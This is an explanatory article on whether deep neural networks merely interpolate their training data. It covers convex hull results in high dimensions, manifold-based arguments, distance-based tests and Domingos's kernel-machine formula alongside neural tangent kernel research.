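# Do deep networks only interpolate their training data? What architecture adds to learned functions

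## What does it mean to say that a network only interpolates?

Machine learning researchers disagree about whether deep neural networks only interpolate their training data, which is a question about what a trained network does with inputs that data did not contain. Training adjusts a network until it gives right or nearly right answers on a finite set of examples. Its users then want answers for other inputs, such as a photograph taken yesterday or a sentence nobody has written before. Some researchers think the network fills in those answers from the nearest examples, much as a person draws a smooth curve through plotted points. Others think the network's design contributes something of its own, and still others think nearly everything comes from the data.

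### Networks and their parts

A neural network is a function with adjustable numbers, called weights. It takes in a list of numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel in an image, and outputs another list, such as a score for each possible label. Its smallest part, the unit or neuron, computes σ(w·x + b). It multiplies each entry of its input x by a weight, adds up the results and a constant b, and applies a fixed non-linear function σ, called the activation function. The most common choice in the literature on this question is ReLU, σ(z) = max(0, z), which leaves positive sums unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. An older choice, the sigmoid σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), maps every sum to a value between 0 and 1. The activation function has to be non-linear because, as Petersen and Zech (2025) note in *Mathematical theory of deep learning*, a network whose activation function is a straight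 line can represent only straight lines and their higher-dimensional counterparts.

Units that share the same inputs form a layer, and the outputs of one layer are the inputs of the next: hₖ = σ(Wₖhₖ₋₁ + bₖ), where hₖ is the list of outputs of layer k and Wₖ is the table of its weights. Depth is the number of layers, and width is the number of units in each. A network of such layers, with every unit connected to every unit in the previous layer, is called a multi-layer perceptron, or MLP. Many modern networks also have residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output, so the layer only has to compute a correction F to its input: hₖ = hₖ₋₁ + F(hₖ₋₁). The activation function, depth, width and pattern of connections together make up the architecture. Engineers choose it before training starts, and training does not change it.

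Training changes the network's weights. A loss function L(w) measures how far the network's outputs are from the correct labels, averaged over the training examples. Gradient descent lowers the loss in many small steps, w ← w − η∇L(w), where ∇L(w) points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest and η sets the size of the step. The training examples affect the weights only through the loss. Two settings of the weights that give the same outputs on every training example therefore have the same loss, even if they give very different outputs on all other inputs.

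### Four claims in one word

The word "interpolate" comes from simpler problems. *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* (Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun, 2021) cites early definitions by Kolmogorov and Wiener for processes that unfold in time. In these definitions, interpolation estimates a value between two observations, and extrapolation predicts the future from the past. "Between" has one meaning on a time line but several for an image with thousands of pixels, and writers on deep learning use "interpolate" for at least four different claims.

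- Exact fit: the network reproduces the label of every training example.
- The convex hull claim: new inputs lie inside the smallest convex region that contains all the training inputs.
- Blending: the network's prediction for a new input is a mixture of the labels of training examples that resemble it.
- Recombination: the network rearranges what its examples contained and never captures the rule behind them.

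In statistics, interpolation usually means fitting the training data exactly. The oldest method that does this is one-nearest-neighbour prediction, which stores the training data and gives each new input the label of the closest stored example. The statistician Cosma Shalizi, in the online notebook *Interpolation in Statistical Learning, or, Memorizing the Training Data* (2024), recalls a classical result that, with enough data and under some smoothness assumptions, this method's error is at most twice that of the best possible rule. So a method can memorise all its training data and still predict new cases fairly well. Deep networks can also memorise their training data, even with randomly shuffled labels.

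Shalizi also calculates the error that memorising causes. Suppose that each label is a true value plus random noise of variance s². A model that fits every label exactly also fits the noise. If someone measures fresh labels at the same inputs, the model's expected squared error is 2s², with s² from the noise it copied and s² from the new noise. Predicting with the true function would give an expected squared error of s². Every exact fit has the same expected error of 2s² at the training inputs. Some exact fits do much better than others at other inputs, but this calculation doesn't show which.

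The convex hull claim is about the inputs alone, not the network. An input x lies in the hull of the training inputs x₁, …, xₙ if it is a weighted average of them, x = a₁x₁ + … + aₙxₙ, with nonnegative weights that sum to 1. Balestriero and colleagues warn against confusing this definition with exact fit. They find that in more than about 100 dimensions, new inputs almost never lie in the hull.

Blending, by contrast, is a claim about the form of the prediction. Its simplest version is the formula ŷ(x) = w(x, x₁)y₁ + … + w(x, xₙ)yₙ, where y₁, …, yₙ are the training labels and each weight w(x, xⱼ) depends on how similar the new input is to one training example. François Chollet's textbook *Deep Learning with Python* gives a looser version that many practitioners have in mind. Handwritten digits, stored as 28-by-28-pixel images, occupy a tiny part of the space of all such images, and any digit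 can be changed smoothly into any other without leaving that part. Averaging two digits pixel by pixel, however, usually doesn't produce a valid digit. Chollet proposes that a trained network approximates the curved surface (the manifold) on which the real digits lie, and handles a new digit by relating it to its neighbours along that surface.

The recombination claim, in its modern form, goes back to the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus. In an interview with Hoffmann in *Not on the Best Path*, he describes a 1998 experiment in which he trained networks with one hidden layer to copy their input, f(x) = x, using even numbers written in binary. The networks could copy some even numbers outside the training set, but they failed systematically on odd ones. Every even number ends in 0 in binary, so no training example had a 1 in the last place. A person who had understood the rule "copy what you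 are given" would copy either digit. Marcus relates this to an old philosophical distinction between the meaning of "even number" and the list of all even numbers, and he thinks networks work with the list.

Exact fit can hold while the other three claims fail. Suppose the training examples are (0, 1) and (1, 3), and the true rule is y = 2x + 1. A straight line through both points fits them exactly and captures the rule. At x = 10, far outside the hull (here the interval from 0 to 1), the line gives the correct value, 21. This prediction is not a blend in the ordinary sense, because no average of the labels 1 and 3 equals 21. If the weights may be negative, 21 is a weighted sum of the two labels, −9 times 1 plus 10 times 3. Whether such a sum counts as a blend matters a good deal when the formula is applied to networks. Blending can also occur without exact fit. A method that averages the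 labels of the five nearest examples always blends, but it usually fits none of its examples exactly.

A network can memorise some examples and still learn a rule. *Rules-and-facts model for simultaneous generalization and memorization in neural networks* (Farné, Boncoraglio and Zdeborová, 2026) analyses a mathematically solvable case in which a network with enough spare capacity learns a rule and memorises the exceptions to it at the same time.

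### Why the data cannot settle it

Between −π and π, the function sin(x) and its degree-9 Taylor polynomial, p(x) = x − x³/3! + x⁵/5! − x⁷/7! + x⁹/9!, differ by at most about 0.007, too little to see on an ordinary graph. Outside that interval they diverge. The sine is 0 at both 2π and 3π, while the polynomial is about 11.9 at 2π and about 796 at 3π. Examples taken only from between −π and π, and measured with ordinary accuracy, therefore give no reason to prefer one continuation to the other.

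*Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?* (Aguilar, Hoelscher and colleagues, 2026) opens with this pair as an example and proves a limit on how reliably any test can tell two candidate functions apart using such data. Suppose the candidates have a root-mean-square difference of ε over the training inputs, and the labels of the n examples carry Gaussian noise of standard deviation s. Then no procedure that uses only those examples can pick the true candidate with probability above Φ(√n·ε/(2s)) both when the first is true and when the second is true, where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. The limit applies to comparing training losses and to cross-validation, which scores a model on examples held back from the same interval.

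For the sine and its polynomial, ε is about 0.00145. With noise of 0.1 and 100 examples, the limit is about 53%, barely above chance, and it reaches 97.5% only at around 73,000 examples. More data from the same interval would eventually distinguish this pair, but a Taylor polynomial of higher degree stays closer to the sine within the interval and still grows without bound outside it.

Even labels with no noise would not determine the function. Suppose some function f fits all n examples. Then f(x) + c(x − x₁)(x − x₂)…(x − xₙ) fits them too, for every number c, because the added term is zero at each training input. Choosing c can give the function any value at any new input, whether that input lies beyond the last example or halfway between two neighbouring ones. Filling the gaps between points therefore takes an assumption too, usually that the function is smooth or that it changes little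 over short distances. Saying that a network "only interpolates" does not explain what determines its answers.

A learner's inductive bias is whatever makes it prefer one of the functions that fit the data over the others. Aguilar and colleagues trace the idea that every learner needs such a bias to Tom Mitchell in 1980 and David Wolpert in the 1990s. They divide the bias into the way the inputs are represented, the way the outputs are represented, and the class of models that connects the two. The choice of representation can even change what counts as interpolation. If each x is replaced by the pair (sin x, cos x), the training interval from −π to π becomes a full circle, and every x beyond it lands on a part of the circle that the training data already covers. Extrapolation in x becomes interpolation on the circle. This representation assumes that the function repeats itself, an assumption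 that doesn't come from the data and would have been wrong for the polynomial.

### What universal approximation leaves open

The universal approximation theorem, in the form that Petersen and Zech prove, covers networks with a single hidden layer and practically any activation function that is not a polynomial. It guarantees that for any continuous function f, any closed and bounded region K of the input space, and any tolerance ε above zero, some network g of this kind stays within ε of f at every point of K.

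The guarantee is only that a suitable g exists. It doesn't limit the number of units g may need or provide a way to find the weights. Gradient descent searches a loss surface that is typically not convex, so the surface can have dips other than the lowest one, and Petersen and Zech point out that gradient descent is not generally guaranteed to reach the lowest. Even if it did, the trained network might not be close to f, because the search uses only the training examples and not f itself.

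The theorem does not cover behavior outside K. Ordinary polynomials are universal approximators in exactly the same sense, yet p(x) departs from the sine just past the edge of the interval. If anything, universality makes the underdetermination worse. On the wider interval from −2π to 2π, some networks come arbitrarily close to the sine, and others come equally close to the polynomial that diverges from it.

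Yet two universal families can differ completely on an unbounded region. One exercise in Petersen and Zech's book is to prove that if a ReLU network and a sigmoid network, each with a single output, compute the same function over the whole input space, that function is constant. A ReLU network's graph consists of flat pieces that meet at creases. A sigmoid network's graph has no creases, and it stays between two fixed heights because the last layer takes a weighted sum of finitely many values between 0 and 1. A function with both sets of properties must be a single flat piece, and that piece must be level to stay between two fixed heights. So although the choice of activation function hardly affects what a large enough network can do on a bounded region, it greatly affects what the network can do outside one.

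### The main positions

Chollet and Marcus are the best-known defenders of the view that networks are interpolators. In his textbook *Deep Learning with Python*, Chollet writes that readers should expect nothing more from a deep learning model than "crude interpolation between its training samples", and he extends the argument to language models in a later chapter. He attributes their success mostly to the structure of natural data, though he also says that a model contains the assumptions built into its architecture. Marcus holds that approximating a function is different from learning it, so networks work near their training data and break down far from it. He has lately left some room for doubt. When OpenAI released a large batch of new mathematical results in October 2026, he wrote in *Brief remark on OpenAI’s giant math drop* (Marcus, 2026) that the system behind them might be a real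 step towards general intelligence or might have "no generality whatsoever".

Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun reject the distinction between interpolation and extrapolation, at least when it is defined by the convex hull. If practically every new input in high dimensions lies outside the hull, then today's successful models are all extrapolating by that definition, and the distinction is useless for predicting how well a model will do. They call for a better geometrical definition. Their objection does not apply to the claim that predictions are blends, or to the claim that networks miss the rule.

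Damien Teney and colleagues argue that the architecture supplies much of the missing structure, because a network's design, and its activation function in particular, favours some functions over others before training begins. Aguilar and colleagues treat architecture as just one possible source of the necessary assumptions, along with pretraining, the format of the inputs and a modeller's knowledge of the subject.

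James Betker argues nearly the opposite in *The “it” in AI models is the dataset* (2023), written after almost a year of training generative models at OpenAI. He claims that models trained on the same data all converge to the same point, given enough weights and training time. He concludes that a model's behaviour is "determined by your dataset, nothing else", and that the architecture is only a means of applying computing power to that dataset. The post gives his impression from many training runs and contains no measurements.

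## Do new inputs fall between the training examples?

The convex hull claim is the easiest of the four to check, because it depends only on where the inputs lie. If the training inputs were pins in a flat board, the hull would be the region inside a rubber band stretched around them. In one dimension, it is the interval from the smallest training value to the largest. When the sample is large, a new value from the same source rarely falls outside this interval. With 50,000 training values, the probability is at most 2 in 50,001, because each of the 50,001 values, including the new one, is equally likely to be the largest and equally likely to be the smallest.

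### Why the chance collapses in high dimensions

More dimensions give a new point more ways to be extreme. A point lies outside the hull exactly when some weighted sum of its coordinates is larger than the same sum for every training point. On a line, this can happen in only two directions. An image with thousands of pixels can be extreme in a vast number of pixel combinations, even if each pixel has an ordinary value. Similarly, a box that covers the middle 90% of each axis fills 81% of a square but only about 0.003% of a 100-dimensional cube.

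Balestriero and colleagues quantify this with a theorem they credit to Bárány and Füredi (1988). They state it for points drawn uniformly from a ball in d dimensions, though others quote a version for Gaussian samples. As d grows, the probability that a new point lies in the convex hull of N earlier ones is supposed to tend to 1 if N is above 2^(d/2)/d and to 0 if it is below. For d = 100, the threshold is 2⁵⁰/100, or about 10¹³ points.

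That threshold is much too low. In Balestriero and colleagues' own simulations, a new Gaussian point in seven dimensions had an even chance of landing in the hull only with about 250 training points. The formula gives 1.6, but enclosing any volume in seven dimensions takes at least eight points. The mismatch gets worse as d grows, so it isn't just the error one might expect from a limit theorem at d = 7. Bonnet, Kabluchko and Turchi (2019), in *Phase transition for the volume of high-dimensional random polytopes*, prove that for a ball the chance approaches e⁻ˣ when N grows like (d/2x)^(d/2). For an even chance, x = ln 2, which gives about 10⁹³ points at d = 100.

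A rough calculation shows where this number comes from. In a ball of radius 1, the share of the volume within distance r of the centre is rᵈ, so in 100 dimensions half of all points lie more than 0.993 from the centre. A new point at that distance can be in the hull only if some training point lies beyond it, in the cap cut off by a flat slice through the new point. The cap's share of the volume is roughly (1 − r²)^(d/2), or about 10⁻⁹³, so it takes around 10⁹³ training points to put one there. The figure 2^(d/2) appears instead to be how large a sample can get before one of its own points falls inside the hull of the rest. That happens at a much smaller sample size, because the innermost point of a large sample is much closer to the centre than a typical new point.

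Other distributions require fewer samples, but still far too many to collect. A typical Gaussian point in 100 dimensions lies about 10 standard deviations from the centre, and fewer than one sample in 10²³ lies beyond it in the same direction. For a solid cube, which contains every image whose pixel values range from black to white, the threshold is about 2.14ᵈ samples, or about 10³³ at d = 100. *A note on volume thresholds for random polytopes* (Chakraborti, Tkocz and Vritsiou, 2020) restates this result, which is due to Dyer, Füredi and McDiarmid. The correction therefore strengthens Balestriero and colleagues' conclusion. However, real images are not uniform samples from a cube, so the theorems don't show where they lie.

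### Images, as pixels and as learned features

Balestriero and colleagues tested three standard image collections: MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR (small colour photographs) and ImageNet (about a million larger ones). They reduced each image to at most 147 pixel values, either by cropping the centre or by blurring and shrinking the whole image. The share of test images inside the hull of the training images fell exponentially as they kept more values. It was negligible at sizes far below those of full images, which have 3,072 values in CIFAR and 150,528 in ImageNet.

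A network might still bring new images inside the hull by computing better features. The paper tests this using the 512 features that ResNet-18, a common image network with residual connections, computes after training on ImageNet. It compares random selections of 10, 20 or 30 of these features with features from a random linear projection of the pixels.

| Test images inside the hull | 10 features | 20 features | 30 features |
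|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, random projection | 83% | 12% | 0% |
| MNIST, trained ResNet-18 | 95% | 52% | 14% |
| CIFAR, random projection | 89% | 41% | 15% |
| CIFAR, trained ResNet-18 | 92% | 21% | 0% |
| ImageNet, random projection | 81% | 48% | 22% |
| ImageNet, trained ResNet-18 | 90% | 26% | 1% |

With 20 or 30 features, training increased the share of test images inside the hull only on MNIST. On the photographs, fewer test images were inside the hull with the trained features than with the random projection. The share for all 512 features cannot be higher, because a weighted average of training points remains one when some coordinates are dropped. But a point outside the hull in the full space can fall inside it when coordinates are dropped, which makes two-dimensional plots of high-dimensional data misleading. Balestriero and colleagues ran eight popular plotting methods on the corners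 of a high-dimensional cube, none of which lies in the hull of the others, and none of the methods preserved that property.

Yousefzadeh (2020), in *Deep Learning Generalization and the Convex Hull of Training Sets*, had already reported that most test images in standard datasets lie outside the convex hull of the training set. In the full version, Yousefzadeh (2021) found that all test images in MNIST and CIFAR-10 do. In CIFAR-10, the farthest test image is about 3,500 from the hull in pixel space, while two training images are on average 4,838 apart and the most distant pair are 13,621 apart. Random points in the same space lie much farther from the hull, so he describes classifying real images as moderate extrapolation.

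Yousefzadeh then looked for a layer in which the test images would fall inside the convex hull of the training images. In a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, they were all still outside the hull in a late layer with 4,096 features and in the last layer, which has only 64. He concluded that there was "no trace" of a learned low-dimensional surface on which the network's task would become interpolation in this sense.

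His next experiment makes that conclusion look less damaging to the interpolation view. In *Decision Boundaries and Convex Hulls in the Feature Space*, Yousefzadeh (2022) moved every CIFAR-10 test image to the nearest point of the training hull and ran the network on it again. Accuracy fell from above 90% to 33% when he did this in pixel space, but did not change when he did it in the 64-feature space. Each nearest point is a blend of a few training images. In feature space, 78% of the images in the blends had the same label as the test image, compared with 27% in pixel space.

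Much of the difference arises because the network's last step draws only flat boundaries between classes in feature space, so any blend of points labelled "cat" is also labelled "cat". Every test image was an extrapolation by the hull definition, but replacing each one with a weighted average of training examples did not hurt the network's performance. The result comes from one small network and one dataset, but it is roughly what we would expect if networks interpolate between learned features.

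### The reply from curved surfaces

Chollet's version of the claim is that networks interpolate along a curved surface, which never depended on the hull of raw pixels. Balestriero and colleagues anticipated this reply by simulating points on a one-dimensional curve that winds through up to seven dimensions. The number of training points needed to keep new ones inside the hull still grew exponentially with the number of dimensions. When they placed four-dimensional Gaussian data in larger spaces, the extra dimensions didn't change the number needed. That number depends on the dimension of the smallest flat space that contains all the data, not on how many coordinates it takes to locate a point on the surface.

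One number, the angle, locates any point on a circle, but no point on the circle is a weighted average of the others. A new point can therefore have a close training example on each side and still lie outside the convex hull of the training examples, which is the set of all their weighted averages.

Bonnasse-Gahot (2022), in *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, accepts this geometry but draws the opposite conclusion. If the angle is what matters, the new point lies between its neighbours, and the hull in the plane is the wrong thing to measure. He trained MLPs and convolutional networks (which apply the same small filter across an image) on MNIST and CIFAR-10, each with a last hidden layer of 128 units. He then trained an autoencoder, a second network that compresses those 128 numbers into fewer and approximately reconstructs them. He fed the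 reconstructed numbers into the rest of the original network, which he left unchanged, and measured its accuracy.

A narrow layer of eight units, and sometimes only four, preserved the original accuracy. In layers of those sizes, nearly all test images lay inside the convex hull of the training images. With 16 units, about half did. More accurate networks needed fewer dimensions, so Bonnasse-Gahot argues that better networks interpolate more, as Balestriero and colleagues define interpolation.

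Compression alone explains part of this result, since even a random projection to ten numbers leaves more than 80% of test images inside the hull, as the table above shows. The more informative finding is that so few dimensions preserve accuracy. But the last hidden layer of a ten-class classifier needs to keep ten classes apart, and the test checks only whether the class can still be identified after compression. The low dimension may therefore reflect what the network retains for this task more than it reflects the images.

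### Distance to the nearest examples

Bonnasse-Gahot proposes a different criterion, under which a network interpolates if its accuracy depends on how close a new input is to the training examples, whether that input is inside or outside the hull. Chollet calls this behaviour local generalisation.

Bonnasse-Gahot could compare the two criteria in the 16-unit layer, where many test images fell inside the hull and many fell outside. He fitted a statistical model that predicted whether the network would classify an image correctly, using hull membership, distance to the nearest training image, and the interaction between them. Distance was the stronger predictor. Images far from any training example were more likely to be misclassified even if they were inside the hull, and images close to one were usually classified correctly even if they were outside it. The effect of hull membership varied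 across networks and datasets. The effect of distance was more consistent, and it was stronger in the better networks, although some distance measures failed for the MLPs on CIFAR-10, which classified poorly.

Chemists have found a similar pattern. Zeni, Anelli and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring the robust extrapolation of high-dimensional machine learning potentials*, studied models that predict the energies of groups of atoms and the forces on them. With only two features per atomic environment, all the test points lay inside the hull of the training set, but with the 10 to 20 features that the models needed for their best accuracy, nearly all lay outside. Many researchers in the field had assumed that such models are accurate because new arrangements of atoms lie inside the hull. Whether a test point lay inside the hull did not predict the model's error, but the density of training points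 around it predicted the error well.

But these were linear models, which fit one weighted sum of fixed features to all the data. Errors that grow where examples are sparse therefore don't prove that a model works by copying nearby examples. A straight line fitted to noisy points also becomes less reliable away from them, even though it applies the same rule everywhere. Bonnasse-Gahot's distances have another problem, because he measured them in features the network had computed. An image that the network cannot classify clearly tends to sit between the clusters of training images, so its large distance is partly a result of the network's difficulty classifying it.

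### Can the manifold version fail?

Chollet's version, stated loosely, is compatible with any result. Manning, which publishes his textbook, summarises the relevant chapter of the third edition as teaching that deep learning generalises by "interpolating over well‑sampled, well‑structured data manifolds". One can then explain a network's success on a new input by saying that the input lay on a well-sampled part of the manifold, and explain a failure by saying that the sampling was too thin or the input was off the manifold.

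Some choice of coordinates will also make almost any new input an interpolation. If a fixed formula reduces each image to one number, such as its average brightness, then by the calculation for one dimension nearly every new image lies between training images, even if the number is useless for the task. *Deep Manifold Part 2* (2025) goes further and merges interpolation and extrapolation into a single operation, "manifold traversal". If every prediction is a traversal, no prediction could count against the claim that networks only interpolate.

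The claim becomes testable when researchers choose the surface and the measure of closeness before seeing the results. Yousefzadeh tested a strict form, that new images lie inside the hull of the network's own features, and it failed. Bonnasse-Gahot tested a weaker form, that errors increase with distance from the examples, and it mostly held. He trained an autoencoder for this test without using the test images or their labels.

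The training points alone don't determine the shape of the surface, and neither test shows what does. Chollet attributes it to the structure of the data. One way to check would be to train networks with different architectures on the same examples and compare their predictions on new inputs equally close to those examples. If the networks consistently disagreed, the examples and their distances from the new inputs would not be enough to determine the predictions.

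### What the hull does not predict

Whether an input lies inside the hull does not determine whether a network classifies it correctly. Image classifiers exceed 90% accuracy on test images that all lie outside the hull. Yousefzadeh's classifier did much worse after he moved the test images into the pixel hull, though some of the drop came from visible damage to the objects in them. In theory, error outside the training region also depends on the function being learned. *Into the danger zone* (2026) proves that for a class of very smooth functions, this error shrinks at a known rate, and that the smoother the function, the farther out this holds.

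In a small experiment, Yousefzadeh also trained three ReLU networks of the same design, each with 30 units, on the same two classes of points in a plane, using a different training procedure for each. All three separated the training points perfectly, but their boundaries differed slightly inside the hull and could also differ outside it. We can therefore infer little about a network's prediction for a new point from where the point lies relative to the hull, because the prediction depends on the function the trained network computes.

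## Is a trained network a weighted sum of its training examples?

When a network is trained by gradient descent, its prediction for a new input equals the output it gave before training plus a sum with one term per training example. Domingos (2020) derived this formula in *Every Model Learned by Gradient Descent Is Approximately a Kernel Machine* and concluded that a deep network "simply memorizes the data and uses it directly for prediction". This is the most precise version of the blending claim. The algebra is sound, but the conclusion doesn't follow, because a sum over examples can do much more than average them.

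### How one example changes a prediction elsewhere

Suppose training takes one small gradient step on a single example with input xᵢ and label yᵢ. Let f(x) be the network's current output at x, and let the loss be ½(f(xᵢ) − yᵢ)². The gradient of this loss with respect to the weights is (f(xᵢ) − yᵢ)∇f(xᵢ), where ∇f(xᵢ) lists how fast the output at xᵢ changes as each weight changes. A gradient descent step of size η therefore changes the weights by

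Δw = η (yᵢ − f(xᵢ)) ∇f(xᵢ).

The same weights produce the output at every other input too. At a new input x, a small change in the weights changes the output by about ∇f(x)·Δw, which gives

Δf(x) ≈ η (yᵢ − f(xᵢ)) ∇f(x)·∇f(xᵢ).

So the step changes the prediction at x in proportion to the error on example i and to the dot product of the two gradients. This dot product, K(x, xᵢ) = ∇f(x)·∇f(xᵢ), is the tangent kernel. It is large when the same weights affect both outputs in the same way, and zero when the two outputs depend on different weights. When it is negative, a step that raises the output at xᵢ lowers the output at x. The formula doesn't include the distance between x and xᵢ.

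The model f(x) = wx has one weight, and the gradient of its output with respect to w is x. If w starts at 0 and training takes a step of size 0.1 on the example (1, 2), the error is 2 and w rises to 0.2. The prediction at x = 100 rises by 0.1 × 2 × (100 × 1) = 20, while the prediction at the training input, x = 1, rises by only 0.2.

### Adding up the steps

Full gradient descent uses every example at every step, so their effects add. As the step size shrinks towards zero, the sum of all the steps becomes an integral over training time t:

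f(x) = f₀(x) + ∫(y₁ − fₜ(x₁)) Kₜ(x, x₁) dt + … + ∫(yₙ − fₜ(xₙ)) Kₜ(x, xₙ) dt.

Here f₀ is the untrained network, fₜ is the network at time t, and Kₜ is its tangent kernel at that time. Domingos rewrites each integral as a product. One factor is the path kernel, P(x, xᵢ) = ∫Kₜ(x, xᵢ) dt, which measures how similarly the outputs at x and xᵢ responded to the weights over the whole of training. The other is a coefficient aᵢ, the average error on example i during training, with each moment weighted by Kₜ(x, xᵢ). The result is

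f(x) = f₀(x) + a₁P(x, x₁) + … + aₙP(x, xₙ).

A kernel machine, an older kind of learning method, makes predictions in this form by storing training examples, scoring a new input's similarity to each one, and taking a weighted sum of the scores. On this basis, Domingos describes a network's weights as a superposition of its training examples. He doubts that deep learning discovers new representations of its data, because the features it uses are gradients of a function that someone chose in advance. He also thinks the formula explains why networks can fail quickly as inputs move away from the nearest training example, as kernel methods tend to do in high dimensions.

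### A sum over examples can leave their range

Suppose gradient descent fits f(x) = wx, starting from w = 0, to the two examples (1, 2) and (2, 4). The weight converges to 2. The tangent kernel is x·xᵢ throughout training. The errors on the two examples, summed over training, are 0.4 and 0.8. At x = 100 the formula gives 0.4 × (100 × 1) + 0.8 × (100 × 2) = 40 + 160 = 200, which is correct if the rule is y = 2x.

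In terms of the labels, the prediction is 20 times the first plus 40 times the second, so the weights sum to 60, not to 1 as in an average. The model is a weighted sum of its training examples in Domingos's sense, and it extrapolates perfectly to an input 50 times larger than any in its training data. Domingos notes that the path kernel of a linear model is the dot product of the inputs. Courtois, Morel and Arias (2022), in *Can neural networks extrapolate?*, add that the formula is exact for linear regression even with ordinary-sized steps, whereas for other models finite steps leave a small remainder.

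A kernel machine with a Gaussian kernel, K(x, x′) = exp(−(x − x′)²/2), can also fit both examples exactly, with coefficients of about −0.67 and 4.41, but its other predictions are very different. At x = 3 it predicts about 2.6, where the rule gives 6. At x = 5 it predicts about 0.05, and at x = 100 its prediction is zero to more than 2,000 decimal places. The Gaussian kernel approaches zero as the distance between its inputs grows, so every term in the sum is close to zero far from the examples.

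Both predictors are sums over the same two examples, and both fit them exactly. They differ only in the kernel. A network's kernel depends on its architecture because the architecture defines the function that gradient descent differentiates. For example, the model f(x) = w sin x has gradient sin x with respect to w, so its predictions repeat every 2π whatever the examples are. A ReLU network's predictions eventually continue in straight lines, so they behave more like those of the linear kernel than those of the Gaussian.

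Domingos writes in his abstract that the architecture builds knowledge of the target function into the kernel. He says that a convolutional network yields a kernel that is unaffected by shifts of the image, and that a transformer, the design behind current language models, yields one with selective attention. He also points out that the peaks of a sine wave can be close in gradient space even when they are arbitrarily far apart as inputs. An input can therefore be similar to a training example, as measured by the kernel, without being near it in input space.

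### When the kernel stays fixed

The formula is simplest when the kernel doesn't change during training. Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018) proved in *Neural Tangent Kernel* that this happens in fully connected networks as their layers become infinitely wide, if the weights start as random Gaussian numbers and each layer's sums are divided by the square root of the number of its inputs. In this limit, the kernel also doesn't depend on the network's random initial weights. Each unit's output changes less during training as the width grows, but together these small changes still change the network's output.

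They also give a recipe for the limiting kernel. It starts from the dot product of the two inputs, S₁(x, x′) = x·x′/n₀ + β², where n₀ is the number of input coordinates and β sets the influence of the added constants. The kernel K₁ of a one-layer network equals S₁. Each further layer updates both quantities:

Sₖ₊₁(x, x′) = E[σ(u)σ(v)] + β²

Kₖ₊₁(x, x′) = Kₖ(x, x′) · E[σ′(u)σ′(v)] + Sₖ₊₁(x, x′).

Here u and v are Gaussian random numbers whose variances and covariance come from Sₖ, E is the average over them, σ is the activation function and σ′ is its slope. Once β is set, the limiting kernel depends only on the activation function, the depth and the variance of the starting weights, not on the training labels.

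With a fixed kernel and squared error, training has an explicit solution. Arora, Du and colleagues (2019), in *On Exact Computation with an Infinitely Wide Neural Net*, write it as f(x) = k(x)H⁻¹y for a network whose output starts at zero. Here k(x) lists the similarities between x and each training input, H is the table of similarities between all pairs of training inputs, and y lists the labels. They prove that a sufficiently wide ReLU network comes close to this prediction at any given input.

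In this regime, the blending formula from the first section is literally true. The weights are k(x)H⁻¹, which depend on the inputs and the architecture but not on the labels. As in the linear example, they don't have to sum to 1.

### Networks that change their kernel

Networks of ordinary width change their kernels as they train. A small example shows how. Let f(x) = a(u·x), where x has several coordinates, u is a list of weights that combines them into one feature, and a is a single weight that scales this feature. The tangent kernel is

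K(x, x′) = (u·x)(u·x′) + a²(x·x′).

Suppose the labels depend only on the first coordinate and the inputs are spread evenly in all directions. Training then stretches u along the first coordinate, and the first term of the kernel increasingly compares inputs by that coordinate alone. The network has learned which feature matters for measuring similarity. This weakens Domingos's point that the features are fixed in advance, because although the formula for the gradients is fixed, their values depend on weights that the data has shaped.

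Researchers call training "lazy" when the kernel stays nearly fixed, and "rich" or "feature learning" when it changes. According to *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (2026), practical networks often operate far from the lazy limit, and a very wide network's regime depends on its width, its learning rate and the scale of its initial weights. *A Theory of How Pretraining Shapes Inductive Bias in Fine-Tuning* (2026) associates the rich regime with finite width and smaller initial weights. *The Principles of Deep Learning Theory* (2021) finds that the ratio of depth to width controls the leading departures from the infinite-width theory. A network can also move from one regime to the other during training, which *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) links to cases where a network first memorises its examples and generalises much later.

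A kernel that the architecture fixes before training can classify images fairly well. Arora and colleagues computed the exact kernel of an infinitely wide 11-layer convolutional network, and it classified 77% of CIFAR-10 images correctly, where guessing would get 10%. That was about 10 percentage points better than the best earlier result for a fixed kernel of a related type, but about 6 points worse than the finite network of the same design, trained without extras such as artificially varied images.

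Fort, Dziugaite and colleagues (2020), in *Deep learning versus kernel learning*, measured how much the kernel's changes during training improve a network. They trained a 20-layer residual network on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 in the normal way, froze its kernel at a chosen moment, and continued training with the frozen kernel. A kernel frozen after three or four passes through the data gave at most a third of the initial kernel's error. One frozen after 30 to 90 of the 200 passes gave about the same error as normal training. The formula's assumption of tiny steps does not explain the gap at earlier freezing times, because normal training continued with very small steps still beat the frozen kernel when the switch came within the first few passes.

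The advantage of feature learning can also grow with the amount of data. Vyas, Bansal and Nakkiran (2022), in *Limitations of the NTK for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning*, trained a convolutional network to tell dogs from horses in realistic synthetic images and compared it with its own fixed kernels. In each case, test error fell roughly as a power of the number of training images.

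| Learner | Exponent | Data needed to halve the error |
|---|---|---|
| Network with normal training | 0.307 | about 10 times as much |
| Fixed kernel at infinite width | 0.213 | about 26 times as much |
| Fixed kernel of the network at its start | 0.185 | about 42 times as much |

Networks a quarter as wide and 16 times as wide had exponents of about 0.28, still well above those of the kernels. With 4,000 training images, widening the network first lowered its error, then raised it toward that of the infinite-width kernel. Vyas and colleagues compared the network only with its own tangent kernels, so some other fixed kernel might do better. They also found that a kernel taken from a network trained on a fixed number of images did not catch up with the network as the data grew.

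The fixed-kernel theory still has defenders. *Revisiting the Neural Tangent Kernel* (2025) argues that one can define features that evolve during training even in the lazy regime. It also describes an earlier word-analogy experiment in which the fixed kernel's accuracy was close to zero, while infinitely wide networks scaled to allow feature learning did significantly better. *Generalization in Nonlinear Least Squares via Learned Feature Geometry* (2026) calls the fixed-kernel approach powerful but notes that it leaves out feature learning by design.

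### What the path-kernel formula leaves open

Domingos's formula remains valid when the kernel changes during training, but it is then less informative. An ordinary kernel machine gives each example a fixed coefficient, whereas the coefficient aᵢ in Domingos's formula depends on the new input x, because it is an average weighted by Kₜ(x, xᵢ). Domingos acknowledges this in a remark after the proof and replies that the coefficients still play a similar role, since examples to which the loss was more sensitive count for more.

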